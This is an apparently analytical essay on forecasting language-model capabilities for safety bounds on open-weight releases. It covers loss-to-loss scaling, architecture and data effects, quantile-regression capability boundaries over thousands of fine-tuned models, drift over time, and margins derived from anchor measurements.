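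| Task | From the other model's loss | From compute | Assuming the new data change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| MMLU-Humanities | 2.8% | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| MMLU-STEM | 6.4% | 5.9% | 11.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 14.3% | 24.8% |

The last column shows how much less accurate a forecast is when it ignores a change of data. Predicting from loss is only modestly more accurate than predicting from a compute curve, but all these models share one architecture and one recipe, which is when compute works best. A 10% error is also larger than it sounds. On a task loss of 2.9 it is 0.29, and a model whose loss is 0.29 below the prediction gives each token of the right answer about a third more probability than predicted.

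Borrowing from the older dataset helps much more when fitting a whole scaling law for the new dataset. With eight models trained on the new data, a law that borrowed from the older dataset explained at least 98.6% of the variation in loss among all 88 models, almost as much as a law fitted to all 88. A law fitted only to the eight models explained between 45% and 97.5%.

The law's weak point is the irreducible loss, which nobody can observe. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* names it as the likely cause if the fits fail beyond 20 times the compute, and the arithmetic supports this. With the other values held fixed, an error of 0.05 in E₀ changes the ARC-Easy prediction by less than 0.1 in the top row of the first table and by about 0.2 in the bottom row. The same error changes the prediction more for larger models because their loss is closer to the irreducible loss, so a margin based on this law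 has to widen as compute increases.

### Changing one thing at a time

All of those models shared a design, which left open how a different architecture would change the relation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They used a Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu as a baseline, changed one factor, and retrained from scratch. The factor changes the relation if the new model's checkpoints form a different curve of task loss against loss on general text from the baseline's. A factor can make training much faster or slower without changing this curve.

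The researchers trained Llama and Mamba models themselves, on FineWeb-Edu, on the web collection C4, and on The Pile, a mixed collection of text, with its copyrighted parts removed. They added published models from other groups, such as the Pythia family. They collected 200 to 800 checkpoints for each configuration. When they compared tokenizers, they measured loss in bits per byte.

Changing the training data moved the curve a long way. The area between the old and new curves, over a range of 2 bits per byte, was 0.22, which is an average gap of 0.11. Even removing duplicate documents from The Pile shifted the curve a little. Changing the tokenizer produced an area of only 0.01, and switching from Llama to Mamba, which processes text in a fundamentally different way, produced 0.02. Changing the model size, context length (how much text the model can take into account) or optimizer settings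 also produced areas of 0.02, and the researchers call these changes negligible.

Mamba never beat random guessing on ARC-Challenge, the harder companion of ARC-Easy, but its loss on the correct answers followed the power law as closely as it did on other tasks. A developer could therefore see progress on a hard task before accuracy improved.

This is the most encouraging finding so far for setting margins. If a new model had a new architecture but familiar training data, its developer could use the record of earlier families to set the margin, and would need to measure only the new model's loss.

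### What is left at equal loss

Small areas between average curves can still hide differences on single tasks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also list six pairs of Mamba and Llama models that had seen about 8 billion tokens of the same data. Here is how closely they match, in loss per token:

| Training data | Parameters | Loss on held-out text of the same kind, Mamba / Llama | Average task loss, Mamba / Llama | ARC-Easy loss, Mamba / Llama |
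|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 421M / 417M | 2.90 / 2.90 | 3.88 / 4.04 | 5.27 / 5.73 |
| The Pile | 421M / 417M | 2.75 / 2.75 | 4.70 / 4.68 | 6.07 / 5.96 |
| C4 | 421M / 417M | 3.17 / 3.17 | 4.75 / 4.78 | 6.34 / 6.25 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 368M / 365M | 2.98 / 2.98 | 4.18 / 4.36 | 5.42 / 5.78 |
| The Pile | 368M / 365M | 2.83 / 2.82 | 4.93 / 5.02 | 6.35 / 6.56 |
| C4 | 368M / 365M | 3.25 / 3.27 | 4.97 / 4.92 | 6.66 / 6.33 |

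The average task losses are close, though less so for the FineWeb-Edu pairs. Changing the training data has a much bigger effect. The larger Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu and the one trained on C4 have the same average loss, 3.58, over five collections of general text, but their average task losses are 4.04 and 4.78, and their losses on MMLU are 2.24 and 5.33.

On ARC-Easy, however, the two architectures differ by up to 0.46, and neither is consistently ahead. Over all five tasks and six pairs, the root-mean-square difference is about 0.175. Some of this difference may be chance, since the comparison doesn't include repeated runs. If we treat 0.175 as a standard deviation for an unfamiliar architecture, the one-sided 95% margin on a single task's loss is 1.645 × 0.175, or about 0.29, but this estimate is weak because it comes from only two architectures.

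When Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared tokenizers, however, some published models with 1.7 billion parameters fell clearly off the curve of the models the researchers had trained themselves. The published models use weight tying, which means that the same table of numbers turns input tokens into vectors and the output into token probabilities. The researchers suspect that this caused the deviation but did not test it. Weight tying is an ordinary design choice that few people would list as a change of architecture. If it can move the curve, a developer can't tell from a model's description whether the model will stay on it. The researchers also cite work in which gradually increasing a model's depth during training changed how loss translates into accuracy.

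The range of models is also narrow. The largest models trained for the study had about 420 million parameters and were trained on at most 8.4 billion tokens, which took roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training the larger DeepSeek-V4 model took almost half a million times as many. The published models go up to 20 billion parameters, but some had too few data points to fit a curve. None of the changes involved a mixture-of-experts model, whose reasoning can differ from that of other designs at equal loss.

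Later experiments have found exceptions among both architectures and optimizers. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide model of 64 layers with a narrow one of 256 layers, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tasks. *Nexus* (2026) describes a change to the optimizer that leaves pretraining loss nearly the same but improves task results. These results make it hard to defend a margin of zero for differences other than training data, though they don't overturn the finding about data.

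Some apparent exceptions to the relation between loss and task performance come from the training data. In a second stage of training described in the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), models with lower final training losses did worse on tasks. The developers think that the text in that stage, only about a tenth of it code, no longer matched what the tasks required. Losses on different training mixes can't be compared, so models need to be measured on the same text. Even then, loss can be a poor predictor of task performance if the training data was filtered or chosen with certain tasks in mind.

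### From task loss to a score

A safety bound is stated in terms of how often a model succeeds, not in units of loss. Two models with the same loss on correct answers can have different accuracy, because a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities they give the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong answer 0.08, and after more training it gives them 0.20 and 0.25. Its loss on the right answer falls from 2.30 to 1.61, but it now gets the question wrong.

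A small improvement per step can greatly raise the success rate on a task with many steps. If a task has 20 steps and the model must get all of them right, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% lifts the rate for the whole task from 36% to 82%. The average loss per step falls by only 0.04, which is well within the prediction errors above.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed another group's published results for 46 common tasks. On 18 of them, or 39%, scores formed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of pretraining loss. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to tell.

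The text used to measure loss also mattered. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and on another web collection, RedPajama, followed the same HellaSwag curve. When they measured it on computer code instead, the C4 models appeared much better at equal loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the same switch reversed which training data looked better.

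Small differences in the set-up also changed the shape of a curve. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project but improved smoothly in another, which used a different number of answer options. In the second project, the models covered too small a range of losses to show the trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

Defenders of the loss view can accept most of this. The reversals come from changing the training data or the text used to measure loss, and defenders already hold that data move the curve. The irregular tasks are irregular in accuracy, while the shifted power law predicts task loss. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also reports that accuracy on single tasks varies considerably between checkpoints, and cites several studies in which bits per byte and averages over tasks were often more reliable. The 39% figure may also be too pessimistic for a forecaster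 who already expects an S-shaped curve, because Lourie and colleagues count sudden improvement as a failure.

The appendix of *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* has better evidence for this reply. Error rates form a separate curve for each of the six training datasets when plotted against training loss, but fall roughly on one curve when plotted against task loss. This suggests first predicting task loss from general loss with a curve specific to the training data, then predicting the score from task loss with a curve that all families share. The second step would then carry over to a family with new data, although Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested it on only one architecture.

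But the difficulty then moves to the second step, for which Brandfonbrener and colleagues could not find a reliable formula. A plain power law from training loss to error rate fails for weak models because it predicts that they do worse than chance. Adding a limit at the chance level improved the fit for HellaSwag and MMLU but seemed to bias it for some easier tasks. If all the models in the data are still guessing, we can't tell at what loss they will stop guessing, even if we can predict task loss well.

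We can at least calculate the margin in separate steps. For MMLU-STEM at a loss of about 2.5, the average extrapolation error of 6.4% is 0.16, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.20 if the errors follow a normal distribution. Combining this with the architecture difference of 0.175 gives √(0.20² + 0.175²) = 0.27, and a one-sided 95% margin of about 0.44 in task loss. The margin in the score depends on the slope of the curve that relates loss to score. It is 0.44 if the score rises by 1.0 on the logit scale for each unit drop in loss, and 1.3 if the score rises by 3.0, which is more than the rough margin of 1.0 for a prediction from compute alone. The scatter of scores around the curve widens the margin further.

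Conversely, a small difference in loss may not matter for accuracy. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compares two 130-million-parameter Mamba models whose losses differ by 0.017. Their average accuracies were 41.7% and 42.0%, and each model scored higher on some tasks.

### What further training adds

All the loss-to-loss evidence concerns models straight out of pretraining, but a bound on open weights has to cover what people can train them to do later. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models trained with different amounts of weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. Models trained with a weight decay of 0.1 reached a pretraining loss of 2.609. Settings of 0.3 and 1.0 gave worse losses, 2.621 and 2.706, but these models did noticeably better after fine-tuning, so a bound that ranked the three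 by loss would put them in the wrong order. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found no effect from weight decay, but they tried only 0.033 and 0.1 and did not fine-tune.

Reinforcement learning can add far more. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. One of his reservations about using loss as a limit is that it does not reflect later reinforcement learning.

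The size of the missing part can be estimated for open models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each one's pretrained model on text newer than any of the models, adjusting for differences in tokenizers. He then used this loss and the release date to predict the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Loss and release date together explain 90% of the variation in scores, and measuring loss on code instead of web text made little difference.

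That is a strong result for loss, across several developers and a wide range of sizes. But at equal loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models gained about 13.3 points a year over the same period, so roughly half of their progress did not come from lower loss. Ivanov attributes such gains mainly to better training after pretraining. If he is right, people can apply next year's methods to weights released today. A bound meant to last two years would then need almost 14 extra points on that index, even if the developer has measured the model's loss exactly.

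## Bounding the best of many families

Forecasters can allow for later fine-tuning by fitting the prediction to models that people have already fine-tuned, and to the top of their scores instead of the middle. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting curve a capability boundary. For each amount of training compute, it gives the score that 98% of fine-tuned models stay under.

This approach estimates an upper level directly, which is what a bound needs. If the data include many families, the most efficient of them already set that level, so nobody has to estimate the new family's offset. The boundary also doesn't depend on offsets following a normal distribution, as a margin of 1.645 standard deviations does. The equation doesn't include architecture, tokenizer or data mix, so the developer of an unusual model can calculate a bound from its compute alone. Anyone can check the method later by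 counting how many new models exceed the boundary.

It seems especially suited to open weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that two teams with the same budget can end up with very different models because the additional training varies so much. The data contain the results of many such attempts, including 633 models built on Llama-3-8B alone, which resemble what happens after an open release more closely than a few fine-tuning runs inside one company would.

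### A line that most models stay under

Ordinary regression penalises squared errors and ends up near the average. Quantile regression uses a different penalty, called the pinball loss. For a chosen quantile τ, such as 0.98, each model adds

τ × (score − line) if its score is above the line

(1 − τ) × (line − score) if its score is below the line

When τ is 0.5, models above and below the line count equally, and the best line is the median. Raising τ increases the penalty for models above the line, so the line moves up until only about 1 − τ of the models remain above it.

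Take five models with the same compute that score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.80, and let τ be 0.75. These are the penalties for four possible lines:

| Line | Penalty from models above | Penalty from models below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.038 | 0.413 |
| 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.113 | 0.338 |
| 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.213 | 0.363 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.413 | 0.413 |

The best line is at 0.50. If the top model scored 0.95 instead of 0.80, the line would stay at 0.50, but the average would rise from 0.47 to 0.50.

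One reason not to use the highest score at each level of compute is that it depends on how many models people happened to train. If scores follow the same normal distribution throughout, the best of 10 models is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. A quantile doesn't tend to grow with the number of models.

The maximum also depends on outliers. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 0.83 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.48 on hard mathematics problems. The next best models on the same base scored 0.36 and 0.08. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but note that isolated spikes like this can come from leaked questions or training aimed at one benchmark. Ignoring such a model when setting a safety bound is right if it memorised the answers, but a serious mistake if somebody found a better way to fine-tune.

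### Thousands of fine-tuned models

Most of the data, about 5,000 observations, come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that tested open-weight models on the same benchmarks in the same way until it closed in March 2025. Zhang and colleagues added about 2,000 models that they tested themselves, many of them released after the leaderboard closed. A model's position on the compute axis is the pretraining compute of its base model, so all fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B have the same position.

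For each benchmark they fitted the curve

boundary = floor + height × sigmoid(a + b × log₁₀ compute)

where b cannot be negative, so the boundary never falls as compute rises, and floor plus height cannot exceed 1. They also tried a constant, a separate level for each range of compute, and a flexible curve called a spline. When they tested these on later models, the share of models under the sigmoid differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for the spline and 3.6 for the constant. A reanalysis with newly written code, *Executive summary*, got the same ranking. It adds that the sigmoid and the spline have practically the same pinball loss on later models, so the sigmoid's advantage is only in coverage.

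At 10²⁴ operations, the boundary fitted to the whole leaderboard is 0.828 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and 0.700 on BIG-Bench Hard. It is 0.563 on MMLU-Pro, 0.539 on MATH Level 5, 0.535 on MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning, and 0.424 on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. MATH Level 5 consists of the 1,324 hardest competition problems in a larger test set, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. When *Executive summary* replaced the 0.98 quantile with the median, the six values fell by 19 percentage points on average, so a bound based on the typical fine-tuned model instead of a very good one would be too low by that amount.

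Fine-tuning raises scores much more on MATH Level 5 and IFEval than on the other four benchmarks. Base models' scores can also hide the benefit of size. On MuSR, larger models are clearly better than smaller ones only after fine-tuning. A developer might therefore give two base models with equal scores the same bound, although the larger one could improve more with fine-tuning.

Base models also more often score lower than other base models that used less compute. The upper edge of the fine-tuned models' scores rises much more consistently with compute. This is an argument for the boundary view, because a bound on open weights concerns the fine-tuned models, which are more predictable.

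### Tests on later models and new families

For their tests over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others lasting three months each. If the boundary from one period holds in the next, about 2% of the later models should exceed it. The table shows the share above the boundary, calculated from their coverage errors and averaged with equal weight across compute ranges. The last column shows the worst range in any of the three tests.

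| Benchmark | July–Sept. 2024 | Oct.–Dec. 2024 | Jan.–March 2025 | Worst range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| MuSR | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| IFEval | 6.0% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 13.5% |
| MATH Level 5 | 4.5% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 17.5% |

On four benchmarks the old boundary was slightly too high for the next period, an error in the harmless direction. On IFEval it was too low at first and then caught up. On MATH Level 5 it was too low every time.

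Most of this seems to be due to the passage of time. *Executive summary* found good coverage on all six benchmarks within the period used for fitting. Between periods, coverage was 2.5 points too low on mathematics and instruction following and 1.4 points too high on the rest. When the reanalysis assigned models to periods at random, this gap of 3.9 points shrank to 0.9. But there are only three comparisons, and the IFEval result depends heavily on one of them.

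The newly tested models extend the check to the end of 2025. They include versions of Qwen3 from Alibaba, Gemma-3 from Google and GPT-OSS from OpenAI, none of which was on the leaderboard. The old boundary mostly stayed above the best of the new models. The exception was again MATH Level 5, where the boundary rose mainly at the high-compute end and changed little for small models.

This is the most direct evidence that a boundary can carry over to unseen families, but it is weaker than the number of models suggests. Of the 1,346 newly tested models that Zhang and colleagues list by base, only 171 are based on Qwen3, Gemma-3 or SmolLM3, and most of the others are based on older models such as Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5. The comparison for new families is also given only as plotted curves, so it doesn't give a developer a coverage rate to rely on.

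Stability over a few months can also be misleading. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, the boundary for GSM8K's school mathematics problems rose sharply between the first two periods and levelled off by the third. By then, more compute brought little or no gain on most of that leaderboard's benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the tests were too old or that models had trained on the questions. When a boundary stops moving for reasons like these, we can't infer that the boundary is also stable for a dangerous task on which models can still improve.

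### Many models, few bases

Quantile regression treats every model as a separate observation. But models that share a base also share its architecture, its pretraining data and whatever else made its family efficient or inefficient. The leaderboard has 633 models built on Llama-3-8B and 288 built on Mistral-7B.

We can roughly estimate how much this matters with a formula from survey statistics. If n observations in a group have a correlation of r, they are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones for estimating an average. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred models built on one base are equivalent to about two independent models, and so are fifty thousand. The formula doesn't apply exactly to a 0.98 quantile, but we clearly can't learn how high a different base might score by adding more fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B.

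This changes what 98% coverage means. Suppose 50 bases each have a hundred fine-tuned models, and all the models from one base exceed the boundary while no others do. Exactly 2% of models are then above the boundary, so the fit looks perfect overall, but the bound fails every time for the developer of that base. The worst range in the table is consistent with this. Between about 2.9 and 3.7 × 10²³ operations, 17.5% of the models exceeded the MATH boundary, compared with about 1% in one neighboring range and none in the other. One strong base could produce such a spike, but the coverage figures don't show whether one did.

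Estimating the boundary from only the best fine-tuned model on each base might suit this purpose better. The boundary would then describe bases, which are what developers release. But this would reduce thousands of observations to a few dozen, which is too few to estimate a 0.98 quantile.

### More attempts and more compute

The boundary is designed so that 2% of models exceed it. That may be acceptable for a company planning its budget, the use Zhang and colleagues had in mind. For a dangerous capability, however, a single fine-tuned version above the stated level violates the bound. If 35 people fine-tune a model independently and each has a 2% chance of exceeding the boundary, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. With 100 people, it is 87%.

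To keep the best of 100 attempts under a bound with 95% confidence, each attempt must have a 0.9995 probability of staying under it. In a normal distribution, that is 3.28 standard deviations above the mean, while the 0.98 quantile is at 2.05. The figures from Mertens and colleagues imply a standard deviation of 0.62 on the logit scale for a new model, so the difference is a margin of about 0.8 above the boundary, which would raise a boundary of 0.54 to about 0.72. That margin is probably too large for attempts on the same base, because their results are correlated, but a margin of zero is certainly too small.

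Predicting releases with more compute than the fitted models is a separate problem, which the time tests by Zhang and colleagues did not address. They tested only on later models whose compute was within the range of the earlier ones, which was a sensible way to isolate the effect of time. The models in these tests used at most about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and the larger DeepSeek-V4 model already exceeds that, at 9.7 × 10²⁴.

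The sigmoid makes extrapolation look safer than it is, because it flattens out at a ceiling estimated from the largest models in the data. Here are two curves with different ceilings:

| Training compute | Ceiling of 0.70 | Ceiling of 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 10²³ | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.69 | 0.93 |

The two curves differ by at most about three points up to 10²⁴ operations, and noisy data could fit either. At 10²⁶ they differ by 24 points. A developer who extrapolates should compare several curves that fit the data about equally well and use the highest forecast.

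A boundary for a dangerous task needs scores on that task from many fine-tuned models at many levels of compute, and it is unclear whether anyone has those scores. Zhang and colleagues reduce the testing needed with an algorithm that picks the models whose results would be most informative about the curve, while keeping every range of compute represented. They treat the amount of testing a model needs as proportional to its parameter count. With about 20% of the full testing they recovered nearly the same boundary, and 5% was enough on GPQA and MuSR. In *Executive summary*, cutting the testing from 20% to 5% roughly doubled the average error across benchmarks, from 0.022 to 0.045. Even a fifth of the testing for such a leaderboard is a lot for one hazard, and most of the people who fine-tuned those models were not trying to make them better at the dangerous task.

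### When the recipe is new

The boundary describes what people have done so far with the models they had. A new recipe or architecture could push it upward, and Zhang and colleagues add that the true boundary may already be higher if the data contain too few models from an unusually good family. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues) examined 92 open pretrained models because smaller models with carefully chosen data or a different architecture sometimes beat larger ones trained on more tokens. A boundary fitted without such a family cannot be used to predict how well that family will perform.

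Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, are a recent example of a new recipe. Epoch AI reports that since OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, while models without this training have gained 6 points a year. A forecast that extended the slower trend would have been 8 points too low after a year. The boundary's compute axis would have been little help in predicting the faster rise, because it leaves out training after pretraining.

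Zhang and colleagues propose watching for too many models above the boundary and then refitting it. This works well for tracking the field, but it doesn't help a developer whose own open release is the model that shows the boundary is too low.

### The margin that mathematics needed

The MATH Level 5 results give a rough estimate of how much higher the boundary should have been. On average, about 4% of the next period's models exceeded it instead of 2%. In a normal distribution, the top 4% begin 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the top 2% begin at 2.05, so the boundary was too low by 0.30 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.62, this is about 0.2 on the logit scale. In the worst range of compute, where 17.5% of models exceeded the boundary, the same calculation gives 0.7.

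| Margin above the boundary | Bound, starting from 0.54 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.54 |
| 0.2, average range of compute | 0.59 |
| 0.7, worst range of compute | 0.70 |

These margins only restore 98% coverage, and only for about three months. They may be too small, because the standard deviation comes from MMLU-Pro and fine-tuning affects mathematics scores more. If the average shortfall simply accumulated, a bound meant to last a year would need a margin of about 0.8, which would take the bound to 0.72.

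The drift was larger over longer periods. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a boundary that depends on parameter count and release date. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on MATH Level 5 rose from 0.03 at the beginning of their data to 0.94 at the end, a rise of 6.2 on the logit scale over three to four years, or roughly 1.6 to 2.1 a year. Part of this rise comes from compute, because developers trained later models of the same size on more text, and a boundary based on compute would already account for that part. Still, a margin of less than about 1.0 logits above the boundary looks hard to defend for a bound on mathematical ability that has to last a year.

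Even MMLU-Pro was less stable over those years than in the quarterly tests. Its boundary at 13 billion parameters rose from 0.15 to 0.52, an increase of 1.8 on the logit scale.

The same fit, together with the new models' advance at the high-compute end, suggests that a margin calibrated on small models would be too small for large ones. On MATH Level 5, the boundary rose by 0.25 per unit of log parameters in the early data and by 0.76 in the late data.

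Leaked questions could account for some of the drift, in which case a dangerous task might need a smaller margin. Zhang and colleagues tested for leakage in another competition, AIME 2025, by checking whether models released after it did better on it than their scores on older problems predict. Across 90 models, they found a small advantage that could be due to chance. But all of those models were released after the older problems, so the test can't show whether leakage raised scores on MATH.

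This benchmark leaves less and less room for a margin. In a comparison by Epoch AI, several models of the GPT-5 generation already scored above 95% on all but the harder competition problems. When the boundary is that close to 100%, adding a margin produces a bound of nearly 100%, and the developer needs a harder test to state anything useful.

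## Measuring the release before predicting the rest

A boundary fitted to earlier models can be too low for the first release with a new recipe. Collecting more data on the earlier models doesn't fix this, but measuring the new model might. According to the fourth view, a few anchor measurements on the new family are worth more than any margin calculated from other families.

A family's offset comes from its data, architecture, tokenizer, training recipe and probably some choices that nobody recorded. A forecaster who works only from other families has to allow for all of these, however many families are on record. A score measured on the new model already reflects all of them, so the developer can see that its model is unusually efficient without knowing why.

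### Borrowing the effect of size

Before release, the anchor has to be a smaller model of the same family. Choshen and colleagues collected the losses of 485 models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. All five constants in the law differ between families, often dramatically. But A and α tend to rise together, as do B and β, so families with very different constants can have similar curves, and one family may still be able to borrow another's constants.

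The researchers then tried to predict a large model's loss from the checkpoints of one smaller model. Within a single model the number of parameters never changes, so the term A / parameters^α is a constant, and the data can't separate it from E. They therefore fixed A and α at values published for other models and fitted only the remaining constants. At equal training tokens, the predicted gain from size is then

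A / (small model's parameters)^α − A / (large model's parameters)^α

and it comes entirely from other families. The small model sets the level of the curve. This is the same division of labour as in Sloth, applied to loss.

The method worked very well for the OLMo family, where checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model predicted the loss of a seven-billion-parameter model to within 1%. It failed for T5-Pile, the one family with an encoder-decoder design, in which one network reads the input and another writes the output. OPT was in between, with errors of 15% to 37%. Those errors grew with the jump in model size, as one would expect if the borrowed part of the formula is wrong.

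If the budget allows more than one small model, Choshen and colleagues recommend about five. These can be much smaller than the target model, since predictions were still reliable for a Pythia model 34 times larger than any in the fit. Using several also reduces the effect of an atypical one. A single atypical Pythia model made many of the fits that included it inaccurate, and cross-validation, which predicts each small model from the others, could not identify it. In 58% of cases, dropping the model that seemed hardest to predict gave the worst possible forecast for the large one.

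Developers can also train the large model itself partway and extrapolate, but a reliable estimate may take up to 30% of the full run. Either way, excluding measurements from the start of training improves the prediction. For some families, excluding those from the first 10 billion tokens reduced errors from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%.

Choshen and colleagues consider 4% about the best error one can typically get, because retraining the same model can change the loss by almost that much. On a loss of 2.5, 4% is 0.10. If a score changes by 1.0 to 3.0 logits per unit of loss, as in the earlier example, the resulting error in the score is 0.1 to 0.3 logits. A 15% error in the loss becomes 0.4 to 1.1 logits, as large as the rough margin for a family that nobody has measured. Their error measure also ignores direction, so it doesn't show how often the large model was better than predicted.

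### The first fifth of a training run

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) predict accuracy, rather than loss, from the start of a run. They trained a small neural network on 144 pretraining runs, with models of 90 million to one billion parameters and 24 datasets. For a new run, the network receives the model's accuracies on a task during the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens of held-out text. It predicts the accuracies for the remaining 80%.

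The test on unseen families used Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which mixes attention with recurrent layers. For comparison, Hu and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy for each task. They gave these curves the true later loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict, but the curves' errors were still about four times as large on the new families as on runs that differed from the fitted ones only in their random start. The network was more accurate in every condition, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, against 3.6 for the curves.

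This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply a loss-to-score curve to a new family, and it is good evidence for measuring the new model first. A version of the network given only the early accuracies, and no token probabilities, kept about 90% of the improvement. But some tasks remained hard to predict. On BoolQ, the average error was 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for always guessing the task's average accuracy. All 66 tasks are classification tasks, so the results may not apply to writing programs or carrying out long tasks.

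A fifth of a run is also a lot of training. For the larger DeepSeek-V4 model it would be 6.6 trillion tokens. A developer could use the method to get a warning during training, but by release the developer can measure the finished model.

### Five scores from the finished model

Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the table. Their method, BenchPress, converts percentage scores to the logit scale and predicts each missing one as

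overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + two-factor correction

The correction allows a model to be better at some kinds of benchmark than at others. It has two factors because predictions of hidden scores got worse with more than two. One factor mostly tracks general capability. The other contrasts coding and long documents with competition mathematics and searching with tools. This approach resembles the principal-component prediction described earlier, but BenchPress can start from whatever scores a model has.

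In the most relevant test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed 1, 5 or 10 of the new model's scores at random, and predicted the others. These are the median errors in percentage points for some of the models:

| Model | Known scores | From 1 score | From 5 | From 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
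| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | 12.0 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 45 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35 | 8.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Median of all 27 | | 9.20 | 4.83 | 2.57 |

Predictions improve greatly and fairly consistently when they use five scores instead of one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that a few scores from the new model improve predictions more than additional older models do. The median error with five scores is also 4.8 points for the eight models with open weights, so the result isn't due to closed models.

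The last column understates the error because it counts the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. For Grok 3 Beta, 10 of the 21 errors are zero by definition, so the median is roughly the smallest of the real errors. This matters least for the three models with more than 60 known scores, which have errors of 4.2 to 5.7 points when ten scores are revealed. Revealing ten scores is probably only a little better than revealing five.

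### What an anchor does to the margin

The gain from anchors can be calculated if we assume that errors follow normal distributions. Let τ be the between-family spread on the logit scale, and let d be the standard deviation of a single anchor score around its family's general level, including noise in the test. Suppose that the new model's n anchors lie y above their central predictions on average. The best estimate of the family offset is smaller than y, because part of y is particular to those tests:

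estimated offset = y × τ² / (τ² + d²/n)

This weighting is called shrinkage. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* uses it to combine a model's measured accuracy on a few questions with an estimate based on its results on other topics. The combined estimates were more accurate than either source alone, and their intervals had close to the stated coverage.

After n anchors, the variance of the offset is

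1 / (1/τ² + n/d²)

which goes to zero as n increases. But the task we want to bound has its own deviation from the family's general level, with a standard deviation of t. The variance of the prediction is therefore

1 / (1/τ² + n/d²) + t²

and the anchors do nothing to the last term. Take τ = 0.6 and d = 0.3. The table gives the one-sided 95% margin for a task that follows the family's general level as closely as the anchors do, and for one that deviates twice as much:

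| Anchors | Standard deviation of offset | Margin, t = 0.3 | Margin, t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first one or two anchors. For the task that doesn't follow the pattern of the others, the margin is about 1.0 even with twenty anchors.

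Anchoring can also raise the bound. If one anchor is 1.0 above its prediction, the estimated offset is 0.8, and the bound rises from 1.10 to 0.8 + 0.66 = 1.46 above the original central prediction. The original bound was then too low, and the developer has learned this in time to correct it.

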